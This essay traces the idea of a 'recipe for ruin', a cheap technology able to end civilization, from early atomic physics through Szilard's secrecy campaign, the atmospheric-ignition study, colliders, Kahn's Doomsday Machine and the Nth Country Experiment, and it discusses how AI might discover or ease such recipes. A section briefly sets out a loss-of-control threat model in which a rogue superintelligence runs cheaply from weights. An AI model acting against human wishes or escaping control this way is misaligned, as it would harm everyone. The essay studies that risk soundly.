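# Recipes for ruin: how the fear of cheap, world-ending technology arose and entered thinking about AI

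## What a recipe for ruin is, and who worries about one

A recipe for ruin is a simple, cheap and easily followed way to make a technology that could end civilization. Nobody knows of one today. Those who worry about the idea think that science may discover one, and that so many people could then use it that eventually somebody would. The physicist Michael Nielsen, co-author of the standard textbook on quantum computing, coined the phrase in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), but the worry goes back to the first years of atomic physics.

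Nielsen approached the idea of a recipe for ruin by imagining an oracle that knows everything. Someone asks it how a bright teenager, with $10,000 and a month's work, could build a world-destroying device without arousing suspicion. Whether an answer exists depends on the laws of physics and the tools people already have, and Nielsen found that people's hunches about it differ enormously. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) added that such technologies would be "near ungovernable". *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gave the fullest definition, describing a recipe that is simple, inexpensive and easy to follow, that is within reach of "an individual or small group with a typical education and typical resources", and that does catastrophic damage to humanity.

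The definition excludes many dangerous things. A large nuclear arsenal is ruinous but very expensive. Nielsen wrote in *Which Future?* (2026) that by 1960 the great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, but maintaining that threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. A handgun is cheap, and in much of the United States almost any adult can buy one, but its owner cannot destroy a civilization with it. Nielsen points out that even Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, was no threat to humanity. A recipe for ruin would be as destructive as the arsenal but cost about as much as a handgun. The best-known example is fictional. Ice-nine, in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, is a form of water that stays solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine, so a single crystal in the sea would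 freeze the oceans.

The category has no sharp boundary. Danger is a matter of degree and depends partly on the world around a technology. Weaponized smallpox, for example, would do much less harm to a population with immunity. The amount of ruin the term requires has also changed. In *ASI existential risk* (2025) Nielsen asks about a technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of people, while the 2023 notes also include "catastrophic world-changing damage". A weapon that killed a billion people would meet only the 2023 definition.

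### Some terms

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of millions or billions of deaths, short of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. It means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so it includes a collapse from which civilization never recovers, even if some people survive. Nielsen, however, uses "existential risk" as shorthand for both levels, because a catastrophe might set off wars or a breakdown of infrastructure that ended in extinction. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, "global catastrophic risk" has no single crisp definition.

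Knowledge and tools are dual use when they can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Nielsen's usual example is quantum mechanics, which helped lead to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. Nielsen concludes from this that human understanding is in a sense always dual use. The claim fits fundamental physics better than it fits particular inventions such as the fire door, which has no obvious harmful use.

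Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them. Alignment would help prevent loss of control, but a murderer could still use a perfectly aligned system to kill.

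### Three roles for AI

A recipe for ruin need not involve AI, but AI can come into the argument in three ways, which people often conflate.

Nielsen argues that an ASI that greatly sped up science could quickly discover things that people would have needed centuries to find, or would never have found, and these might include a recipe for ruin. The recipe would have to exist and the system would have to be able to find it, which the 2023 notes treat as separate matters. Even an ASI would be far from all-knowing. In a field like medicine, where so much depends on the accidents of evolution, it would need experiments and observations, as human scientists do.

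An AI system might also help people follow a recipe that experts already know, which would not require superintelligence. Work on dangerous pathogens or nuclear weapons takes considerable expertise today, and a system that explained each step and caught a beginner's mistakes could reduce the expertise needed. Uplift is the ability an AI system gives a person beyond what they could do with other tools. Researchers can measure it on existing systems by comparing people who have the AI with people who do not. Running the same kind of test on finding new recipes would be dangerous, because a success would produce one.

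The AI system might also be the recipe itself, though Nielsen's usage has changed on this point. In 2024 Nielsen held that the expense of a very large rogue ASI kept it from being a recipe for ruin, but that one running on modest hardware from some Python code and a file of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) would be one. By 2026 Nielsen was describing ASI as "a kind of recipe for ruin" without any condition on price. The earlier usage is more helpful because a few governments could in principle monitor a few enormous data centres, but not every computer on which somebody might start a dangerous program. The difference between expensive and cheap systems may not last, though. Nielsen noted in 2023 that small open-source groups were already getting better results than GPT-3, a language model that had taken a large team and a large budget only a few years before.

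### The existential-risk community

Many of the people who turned these worries into a field of study met online. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan (2020) writes in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that in the 1990s the internet brought together scattered groups interested in transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human biological limits. One meeting place was the Extropians mailing list, named after a strongly optimistic and mostly libertarian branch of the movement. Its subscribers argued about nanotechnology and superintelligent machines, and they included Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then in his teens.

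In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to hasten the arrival of superintelligence and later to make it safe. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it was the best-known academic centre for the subject until the university closed it in April 2024. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

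Tallinn also became one of the field's main private funders. A larger one is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligence before co-founding DeepMind in 2010, and both OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) gave safety as a reason for their existence. The community includes people who study the danger, people who pay for that research and people who build the AI systems, and a fair number move between these groups. Nielsen suspects that the early warnings about AI inspired some of the founders of today's leading AI companies.

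*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises the field for a technocratic outlook and for paying almost no attention to research on genocide and its prevention. In *Elites Against Extinction*, Harper (2021) finds a dark history behind ideas about human extinction and how to prevent it. These criticisms concern who worries and what they overlook, and leave open whether a recipe for ruin could exist, but they are a reason to examine the community's favoured remedies closely.

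### When people began to think humanity might end itself

Moynihan, who has worked at both the Oxford and the Cambridge institutes, has written a history of the idea of human extinction. So has Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who once belonged to the existential-risk community and is now among its sharpest critics. Both start from the fact that for most of recorded history people in the West thought permanent extinction impossible. Ancient philosophers did describe disasters that wiped out humankind, but they expected humankind to return. Moynihan traces this to what philosophers call the principle of plenitude. Its stronger form, as explained in an interview with Rob Wiblin, is that whatever can happen will happen, reliably and repeatedly. In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), Torres distinguishes weak extinction, which is temporary, from strong extinction, which is permanent.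 Torres argues that Christianity made even weak extinction unthinkable, because it taught that human beings had immortal souls and a part to play in God's plan.

The two historians disagree about what ended this confidence, and when. In *X-Risk* (2020), Moynihan credits the science and philosophy of the Enlightenment. In Moynihan's timeline, speculation about extinction as a natural event begins in the 1750s. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth perished our species would irreversibly disappear with it, and in 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande worked out the likelihood of a collision with a comet. The first speculation that humans might cause their own extinction comes in 1844, from the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky, who was reacting to Thomas Malthus's theories of overpopulation. Odoevsky imagined that population growth and exhausted resources would wreck civilization,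 and that the species would then kill itself in an explosion.

Torres, whose *Human Extinction* (2024) begins with the Presocratics, puts both steps later. In Torres's account, strong extinction became thinkable in the nineteenth century, when educated people began losing their religious faith. It became credible in the 1850s, when physicists realized that the second law of thermodynamics meant the sun would burn out. Moynihan includes the same prediction in his timeline but considers it too remote to have troubled many people.

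*A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* (Torres, 2023) traces the fear of human self-destruction to 1954. That March the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Torres recounts that physicists expected a yield of about six megatons and got about fifteen, and that traces of the fallout turned up in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and parts of Europe. Torres's evidence is the change in what people wrote. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell said that mankind might perish, but the worst outcome he described was the loss of all large cities and a return to small farming communities. After the test he wrote of "universal death". The word "omnicide", meaning the murder of everyone, appeared in 1959 in an article by the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan.

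Much of the gap between 1844 and 1954 arises because the two historians are dating different things. Moynihan looks for the first person to have the thought, and Torres for the time when it was common and had respectable science behind it. Torres knows of earlier fantasies but sets them aside because few people took them seriously, and Moynihan agrees that nuclear weapons turned extinction from a speculation into a pressing matter of policy. The date 1945 remains in dispute. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, Bostrom dates the first man-made existential risks to that year, which is a claim about the danger and could be true even if hardly anybody noticed it at the time. Torres's claim about public fear looks sound on the whole, but it needs the "almost" in the statement that almost nobody wrote of extinction before 1954, because Moynihan's timeline has the physicist Leo Szilard suggesting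 a planet-killing bomb in 1950.

Moynihan and Torres also draw different lessons. Moynihan sees humanity's discovery that it could vanish as perhaps one of its crowning achievements, because people can take responsibility for their future only once they know what is at stake. Torres calls the shift of the 1950s a trauma and treats it as a caution. Recent studies, Torres writes, suggest that an all-out thermonuclear war would not kill everyone. Russell and Einstein were right to worry, given the science of their day, but they were wrong about extinction. Torres guesses that today's warnings about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks) repeat the mistake, but concedes that a thousand failed prophecies do not make the next one false. The caution applies mainly to predictions that nobody will survive. A recipe for ruin only has to end civilization,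 so Russell's 1945 forecast would qualify even though it left scattered farming villages.

### Five questions

Neither history covers price in much detail. Odoevsky imagined the whole species acting together, and Russell feared governments with enormous arsenals. A recipe for ruin needs only a few people, so it raises questions that a war between great powers does not. Nielsen listed what one would have to hope for: that no recipes exist, that ASI could not develop them if they did, that safeguards would keep people from learning them from the AI, and that nobody would have both the wish and the ability to use one. If one drops the assumption that AI is involved, these hopes become five questions to ask about any case, from radium to engineered viruses.

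1. Does a recipe exist? The answer depends on the laws of nature, and also on the defences that the world happens to have at the time.
2. Who can find it? Some discoveries take a state laboratory and thousands of staff, and others take one person with a good library. A secret that was expensive to discover may still be cheap to copy.
3. Who can follow it? Written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and from one another, and its absence may defeat a beginner who has every document.
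4. Who would want to? The number of such people matters only in combination with the number who are able. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one person in ten million would use a recipe for ruin, whatever their level of skill. If a thousand people can follow it, the odds are about one in ten thousand that any of them is such a person. If a billion can, there will be about a hundred.
5. What would stop them? Candidates include control of materials, secrecy, policing, vaccines and safeguards on AI systems, and each of them works against some recipes and does nothing about others.

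## Atomic physicists and the question of whether a bomb could end the world, 1903 to 1960

In an article of May 1903, quoted in Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), *Nuclear Fission*, the British chemist Frederick Soddy called the Earth a storehouse of explosives, possibly waiting only for "a suitable detonator". In a lecture to the Corps of Royal Engineers in 1904, he suggested that all heavy matter probably holds as much energy as radium does. Nature releases this energy very slowly, but Soddy said that a man who got his hand on the lever controlling its release would have "a weapon by which he could destroy the Earth if he chose". Today in Science History's *Atomic Energy Quotes* takes the remark from a 2004 reference book, but the Royal Engineers printed the lecture in their professional papers in 1904.

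Working in Montreal from 1901, Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford had discovered that radioactive atoms turn into atoms of other elements. As Sclove (1989) recounts in *From Alchemy to Atomic War*, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde then found that this process releases about a million times as much energy as the same weight of any chemical explosive. But radium takes thousands of years to release its energy, and nobody knew how to speed this up. Soddy pointed out the main obstacle, which was that a radium atom that breaks up doesn't set off its neighbours the way each bit of an ordinary explosive does.

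The usual wording of Rutherford's joke, that "some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe unawares", comes from a biography that A. S. Eve published in 1939, two years after Rutherford's death. The earliest printed version that Badash and colleagues cite is an article by W. C. D. Whetham in the *Quarterly Review* for January 1904. According to Whetham, Rutherford had playfully suggested that the right detonator might start a wave of atomic disintegration through all matter and turn the whole globe into helium or similar gases. This version doesn't mention a fool, and it has only the Earth destroyed, not the universe. Still, Rutherford was joking about an accident, which is what physicists worried about for most of the next half-century, whereas Soddy had in mind a man who destroys the Earth on purpose.

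H. G. Wells imagined atomic energy being used deliberately as a weapon. He read Soddy's popular book *The Interpretation of Radium* on holiday in Switzerland in the summer of 1913, and it inspired his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which he dedicated to the book. Scientific American's review, *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914), noted Soddy's influence. In the novel, a lone scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, and in the late 1950s aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on more than two hundred cities. The survivors set up a world government. States cause most of the destruction, but Wells also considered the danger from small groups. His narrator explains that by the time of the war a man could carry in a handbag enough energy to wreck half a city, and "any little body of malcontents could use it". Such a weapon falls far short of destroying civilization,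 but it is closer to a recipe for ruin than anything in Soddy.

Soddy read the novel and praised it, but did not believe in its happy ending. Before the First World War he had written mainly about using atomic energy to make deserts fertile and thaw the frozen poles. From 1915 he gave public lectures on atomic war. *The Central Role of Energy in Soddy's Holistic and Critical Approach* (Trenn, 1979) reports that in 1917 he warned that whoever controlled this energy could depopulate any part of the world, or all of it. Soddy thought the discovery of how to release it was inevitable and hoped only that it would come after society had reformed itself. He spent much of the rest of his career on a scheme for changing the monetary system, which few scientists or economists took seriously.

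### Why the Earth had not already exploded

In January 1922 Rutherford told the chemist Arthur Smithells that he slept soundly at night, because if atomic disintegration of this kind were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". The argument is good, within limits. The Earth is billions of years old, matter on it has been through great heat and pressure, and no wave of disintegration has ever started.

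Francis Aston, whose measurements of atomic weights showed how much energy hydrogen would release if it turned into helium, was less consistent. In an address that *Nature* printed in November 1922, he raised the possibility of such a process detonating all the water on Earth at once, but dismissed it as too remote to take seriously. He compared people who wanted to suppress the research to apelike ancestors grumbling about cooked food. In his Nobel lecture less than three weeks later, he said that this "remotest possibility must always be considered", and that the universe might learn of the experiment's success from the appearance of a new star.

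The American physicist Robert Millikan blamed Soddy for starting the scare. Millikan believed that the creator had built "some foolproof elements" into nature. He also argued from Aston's figures that only the heaviest elements, which make up less than one per cent of matter, would release energy when they broke up. Badash and colleagues note that he ignored the energy light elements release when they fuse, and that one per cent of the Earth's crust is still a great deal of material.

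Rutherford's style of argument led Otto Frisch to a wrong conclusion in 1939. Frisch, one of the two physicists who had just explained how uranium atoms split, heard a colleague suggest that the splitting might spread from atom to atom. He concluded that it could not, because otherwise there would be no uranium deposits left in the ground. But in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced such a reaction by purifying natural uranium and stacking it among blocks of very pure graphite. No ore deposit is arranged that way, and the fact that something has never happened in nature is reassuring only about arrangements of matter that have occurred there. In 1972 French scientists found that one natural deposit had in fact sustained a reaction. The uranium at Oklo, in Gabon, had run as a slow reactor about two billion years ago, when natural uranium was richer in the isotope that splits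 most easily.

### Szilard's chain reaction and his campaign for secrecy

On 12 September 1933 the newspapers carried a speech in which Rutherford called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The remark annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin a few days after the Reichstag fire and was living in London. Szilard remembered Wells's novel. While out walking, he realized that the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered at Cambridge the year before, might offer a way around Soddy's old obstacle. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could release four, the four could release eight, and so on. After eighty doublings there would be about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The details of the walk come from Szilard's recollections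 many years later, but his patent applications show that he had the idea by the spring of 1934.

Szilard tried to interest Rutherford, beginning with a less practical scheme that used charged particles. He told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of the office. Szilard then assigned the chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret. He wrongly thought the reaction would work with beryllium, and later with indium. In December 1938, after indium had failed too, he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

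That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and Frisch named the process fission. When the news reached Szilard, now in New York, he cabled the Admiralty to say it should disregard his letter.

A chain reaction in uranium would be possible only if the splitting released spare neutrons, and several laboratories set out to look for them. Szilard wanted anyone who found them to keep the result secret, to avoid helping Germany. Around 1 February 1939 he suggested this to Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and valued the openness of science. By March, with evidence of spare neutrons in hand, Szilard and Teller had persuaded him. The physicists at Columbia University would send their papers to the *Physical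 Review* to establish who had been first, but ask the editor to hold them back. The editor agreed, and Szilard's group also persuaded Niels Bohr, as well as John Cockcroft and Patrick Blackett in England.

Frédéric Joliot in Paris would not join, and on 22 April 1939 his team published an estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days physicists at Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities, one group about a source of power and the other about an explosive. On 29 April officials at a conference in Berlin decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. The British government had begun asking about Belgian uranium three days earlier. In the Soviet Union, Igor Tamm is said to have told his students that someone could now build a bomb to destroy a city.

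Szilard's plan needed everyone in the field to agree, so a single refusal undid it. It was also weak because any well-equipped laboratory could make the discovery. C. P. Snow recognised this when he wrote that summer that building the bomb raised no ethical problem because there was no secret. The plan had more success by the middle of 1940, when Europe was at war and American physicists were withholding their papers. At Szilard's urging, Fermi withheld one showing that sufficiently pure graphite worked well in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured less suitable graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the missing paper mattered, since cost also influenced the German officials' choice.

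The main barrier to building a bomb was obtaining the material, not the knowledge. In the spring of 1939 Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country", because the useful form of uranium is rare and very hard to separate from the rest. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, showed that a bomb needed kilograms of it, not tons, which put the task within reach of a large state in wartime, though still at enormous expense. Szilard had been right that the secret would get out, but the world was lucky that the secret alone was not enough to make a bomb. Bostrom later considered what would have happened without that luck in his "easy nukes" thought experiment.

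### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

Aston's idea of a new star came up again in the summer of 1942, when J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists at Berkeley to think about bomb design. Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea. If the reaction spread, it would kill everyone. Hans Bethe doubted it from the start, but Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's work at Chicago. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

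The theorists satisfied themselves well before the first test, in July 1945, that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602, August 1946). An ordinary fire spreads if each newly heated patch gives off more heat than it loses, and their argument applies much the same test to air. In very hot air, the gain would come from nitrogen nuclei that collide, react and throw out fast particles. The loss comes through the electrons, which take energy from the nuclei and give off radiation as they swerve past them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The air would ignite at any temperature where the gain exceeded the loss.

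Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made the assumptions most likely to predict disaster. In their worst case, two nuclei always reacted if they came close enough to touch, and every reaction released the most energy that seemed plausible. Even under these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

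No bomb could heat enough air to 100 billion degrees to start a self-sustaining fire. By their estimate, the fire would have to start in a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, with all the energy going into the air, whereas a real fission bomb would put at most about one per cent of its energy there. Even with a bomb on that scale, the electrons would also lose energy to the surrounding light, and the reaction would die out after a few hundred metres.

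The three physicists called it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could spread, but left open a remote chance that it could do so through some more complicated way of burning that they had not analysed. They also wrote that the complexity of the argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood did some of that work in a 1979 paper for *Physical Review A*, and found that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could carry such a reaction. Bethe made a stronger claim in a 1991 interview, which undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums, saying that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

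The best-known figure for this risk, "three in a million", has very little support. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. LA-602 gives no probability, and its safety factor of 1.6 cannot be converted into one. The figure circulated anyway. When it appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the 1970s, Bethe protested: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Clark (2001), replying on the Extropians mailing list to a request for a reference on the ignition question, had also heard the figure but could not remember where.

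Bethe was right about the physics, since the laws of nature either allow the air to burn or do not. But in 1942 Compton had to rely on a calculation that could be wrong when he decided whether to go ahead. A probability makes sense for that decision, even if nobody knew how to estimate it.

### The calculation that was wrong

In 1954 some of the world's best weapons physicists did get a calculation wrong. Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb test that frightened Russell, yielded about 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT. Sources differ on what its designers had expected. Clark gives 5 megatons, and that only if everything went perfectly. Nielsen and Torres both give 6, the usual figure in histories of the test, which would make the actual yield two and a half times the forecast.

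The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers expected only lithium-6 to react. But the other form, lithium-7, also produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, so the bomb had far more fuel than they had planned for. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Nielsen is glad that they made their mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that American physicists made two major calculations about thermonuclear reactions and got one right and one wrong. He argues that no one should risk humanity's future on that level of reliability, though he does not conclude that there was an even chance of burning the atmosphere.

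The comparison is a little unfair to LA-602. Bravo's designers were estimating the most likely yield, while Konopinski and his colleagues made pessimistic assumptions at every step, and their safety margin grew thin only at temperatures far beyond those of any bomb. But an error as large as the one at Bravo would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. The type of error is more worrying, because Bravo's designers had left out a reaction altogether. A safety factor can allow for a wrong number in the calculation of a known process, but not for a process nobody has thought of.

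### Colliders and the chance of a flawed argument

Physicists had to answer a similar question in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start a machine for smashing gold nuclei together. Newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the Earth in one of three ways. The collisions might make a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet, tip empty space into a lower-energy state in which atoms could not exist, or produce a lump of "strange matter" that turned the ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter, much as the fictional ice-nine freezes water.

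The laboratory's director asked four physicists, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to look into it. They had theoretical reasons for thinking each scenario close to impossible, and they also had a modern form of Rutherford's 1922 argument. The Moon has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, some of them with more energy than the collider could supply.

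Frisch's mistake about uranium is a reason to check whether cosmic-ray collisions are really equivalent to those in a collider. One clear difference is the speed of what they produce. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus on the Moon, whatever comes out is moving at close to the speed of light and might pass straight through. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave something nearly at rest, which would stay in the Earth. In 2008, when the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was about to start, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this difference by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars. These are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, and astronomers can see very old ones that have survived bombardment by cosmic rays.

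Another objection is that nobody could survive the Earth's destruction to report it. Our existence would then be poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because we have to exist to ask the question. Max Tegmark and Bostrom addressed this objection in 2005. They reasoned that if such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that natural disasters sterilize a planet like ours less than once in a billion years, and that if cosmic rays cause so few, a collider should be safe too.

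Even a very small chance of disaster matters when everyone could die. One group of physicists used astronomical evidence to put an upper limit of about one in 50 million on the chance of disaster from the Brookhaven machine. Adrian Kent replied in 2004 that, with six billion people in the world, this limit was compatible with an expected 120 deaths. Nobody would approve an experiment that was going to kill 120 people. Kent accepted that the case for safety also rested on theory, but thought the limit alone should not have reassured anyone.

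Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew a general lesson in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety report may conclude that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand if this one does. The formula's term for a flawed argument is then one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report. Scientific papers contain serious errors much more often than once in a billion, so an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion does not show that the actual risk is that low. Further independent arguments help, because they would all have to be flawed at once.

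This does not make colliders dangerous. The danger depends on how likely disaster would be if the safety argument failed, and for most experiments that is still next to nothing. A mistake in a proof that kettles cannot destroy the Earth would not be a reason to stop using kettles. Teller's worry was different, because a bomb would heat the air further than anything on Earth had before, and nitrogen nuclei do release energy when they fuse. The Brookhaven and Geneva machines have run for many years without harm, as expected, though that record is weak evidence about risks that small.

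Colliders and the first hydrogen bombs are far from being recipes for ruin, because only a government or a group of governments can pay for them, and a committee can review the danger before anyone uses them. But if the air could have burned, the first test might have ended the world without anyone intending harm.

### What it would cost to kill everyone

After setting aside the question of ignition, physicists turned to radioactive contamination. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had already noted that even a reaction that died out might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (March 1947), Reines estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air dangerously. Because the danger now depended on the number of bombs, it also depended on their price.

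On 26 February 1950, less than a month after President Truman announced the hydrogen bomb programme, Szilard publicly raised the possibility of a world-ending bomb in a radio discussion with Bethe and two other scientists. He explained that a hydrogen bomb releases many neutrons. If its makers surrounded it with a suitable material such as cobalt, the neutrons would make the material radioactive and the wind would carry the dust round the world. He estimated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be enough to kill everybody. One of the others asked whether any nation would do that rather than lose a war. Szilard did not know, but he thought either side might threaten to do it, and he asked who would dare to ignore the threat.

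The Atomic Energy Commission dismissed Szilard's idea, but the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked the chemist James Arnold to check it, and he concluded that it was feasible. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a weapon. Szilard expected that only a few of these bombs would make the whole world uninhabitable, but Nielsen doubts that they would be so destructive. Szilard wanted to warn people off, much as in 1939, but this time he described the danger in public instead of asking for silence. He may have judged that a weapon only a superpower could afford was safe to discuss.

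In June 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb and joined the Atomic Energy Commission that year, published an essay in *Fortune* called "Can We Survive Technology?" He argued that more powerful technologies had always been able to spread over more territory, but now no more territory was left, and for the explosives that people would have by 1980 "the globe is dangerously small". He was also concerned that people might soon be able to change the climate on purpose, for instance by spreading a thin layer of dark material over the polar ice so that it absorbed sunlight and melted. Von Neumann thought this would cost about as much as building the railways had, a large sum that many countries had nonetheless managed to raise. Any nation that altered its own climate would also affect the climate of every other country.

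Von Neumann saw no way to ban only the dangerous techniques. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate "the lions from the lambs", and that "for progress there is no cure". He thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe for survival in advance, and said that people needed patience, flexibility and intelligence. This advice is thin, but his diagnosis has lasted, and Nielsen's claim that deep understanding is always dual use is close to it. Von Neumann still assumed that the actors would be nations.

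In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank, asked readers to suppose that for, say, $10 billion somebody could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owners bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer, which sets it off if five nuclear bombs explode over the United States. Kahn called this a Doomsday Machine. The $10 billion is an assumption in that passage, meant to focus readers on the strategy instead of the physics, though later writers often treat it as an engineer's estimate.

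On paper the machine is an excellent deterrent because it is frightening, human hesitation could not stop it, and it is cheap. Its $10 billion price was about a fifth of annual US defence spending. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it. An accident or a misjudgement would kill everyone, and apart from some scientists and engineers, almost no one he described it to would accept that. He used their reaction to unsettle people who were content with ordinary deterrence, which also rested on a threat to kill enormous numbers of people if something went wrong.

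Kahn's figure of $10 billion was five times the cost of the wartime atomic bomb project, in the dollars of the day. That would have been cheap for the United States and affordable for the Soviet Union, but nearly everyone else could not have afforded it. The bright teenager in Nielsen's question to the oracle has $10,000, a millionth of Kahn's figure even before allowing for inflation.

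## Tests of whether outsiders could design a nuclear weapon, 1964 to 1979

France tested its first atomic bomb in early 1960. American intelligence analysts had spent years asking which country would be the fourth to get one. They then began to worry about an indefinite number of others, which they called the Nth country problem, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The number would depend largely on whether a government could design a bomb without stealing secrets. In the spring of 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested this by asking a few young physicists to design one.

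### The Nth Country Experiment

The laboratory first assigned David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, to work on the problem half-time. Robert Selden, an Army officer who also had a new doctorate, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden had taken one, but all he knew about explosives was that TNT was one. At his job interview, Selden tried to recall all the nuclear physics he could, and he found it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he remembered.

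According to the operating rules printed in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the experiment was meant to find out whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no classified information. A handful of the bombs had to be enough to give a small nation a significant effect on its foreign relations. The three physicists could read anything unclassified and ask for help with computing. If they wanted an experiment done, they described it on paper, and a committee of senior staff wrote back with the result. All discussion of substance with the committee had to be in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. American law treats a weapon design as secret from the moment it is created, so the physicists also needed security clearances to work on their own ideas.

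They kept a list of possible leaks. One entry was about an interesting paperweight on the desk of a colleague down the hall. They never asked what it was, but admitted they probably speculated about it only because they had seen it in a weapons laboratory. Government reviewers have since deleted much of the list, so outsiders cannot judge how much such hints helped.

The physicists had a first complete design by December 1965. They later wrote that they would have submitted something at that level if they had known how long a better design would take. They also said they could have finished much sooner with the simpler of the two types of bomb the United States dropped on Japan in 1945, but they chose the other partly because it was a more appealing problem. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, the Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, remarked that a real government might be more interested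 in quick results. Even with the more complex design, the whole effort took only three person-years.

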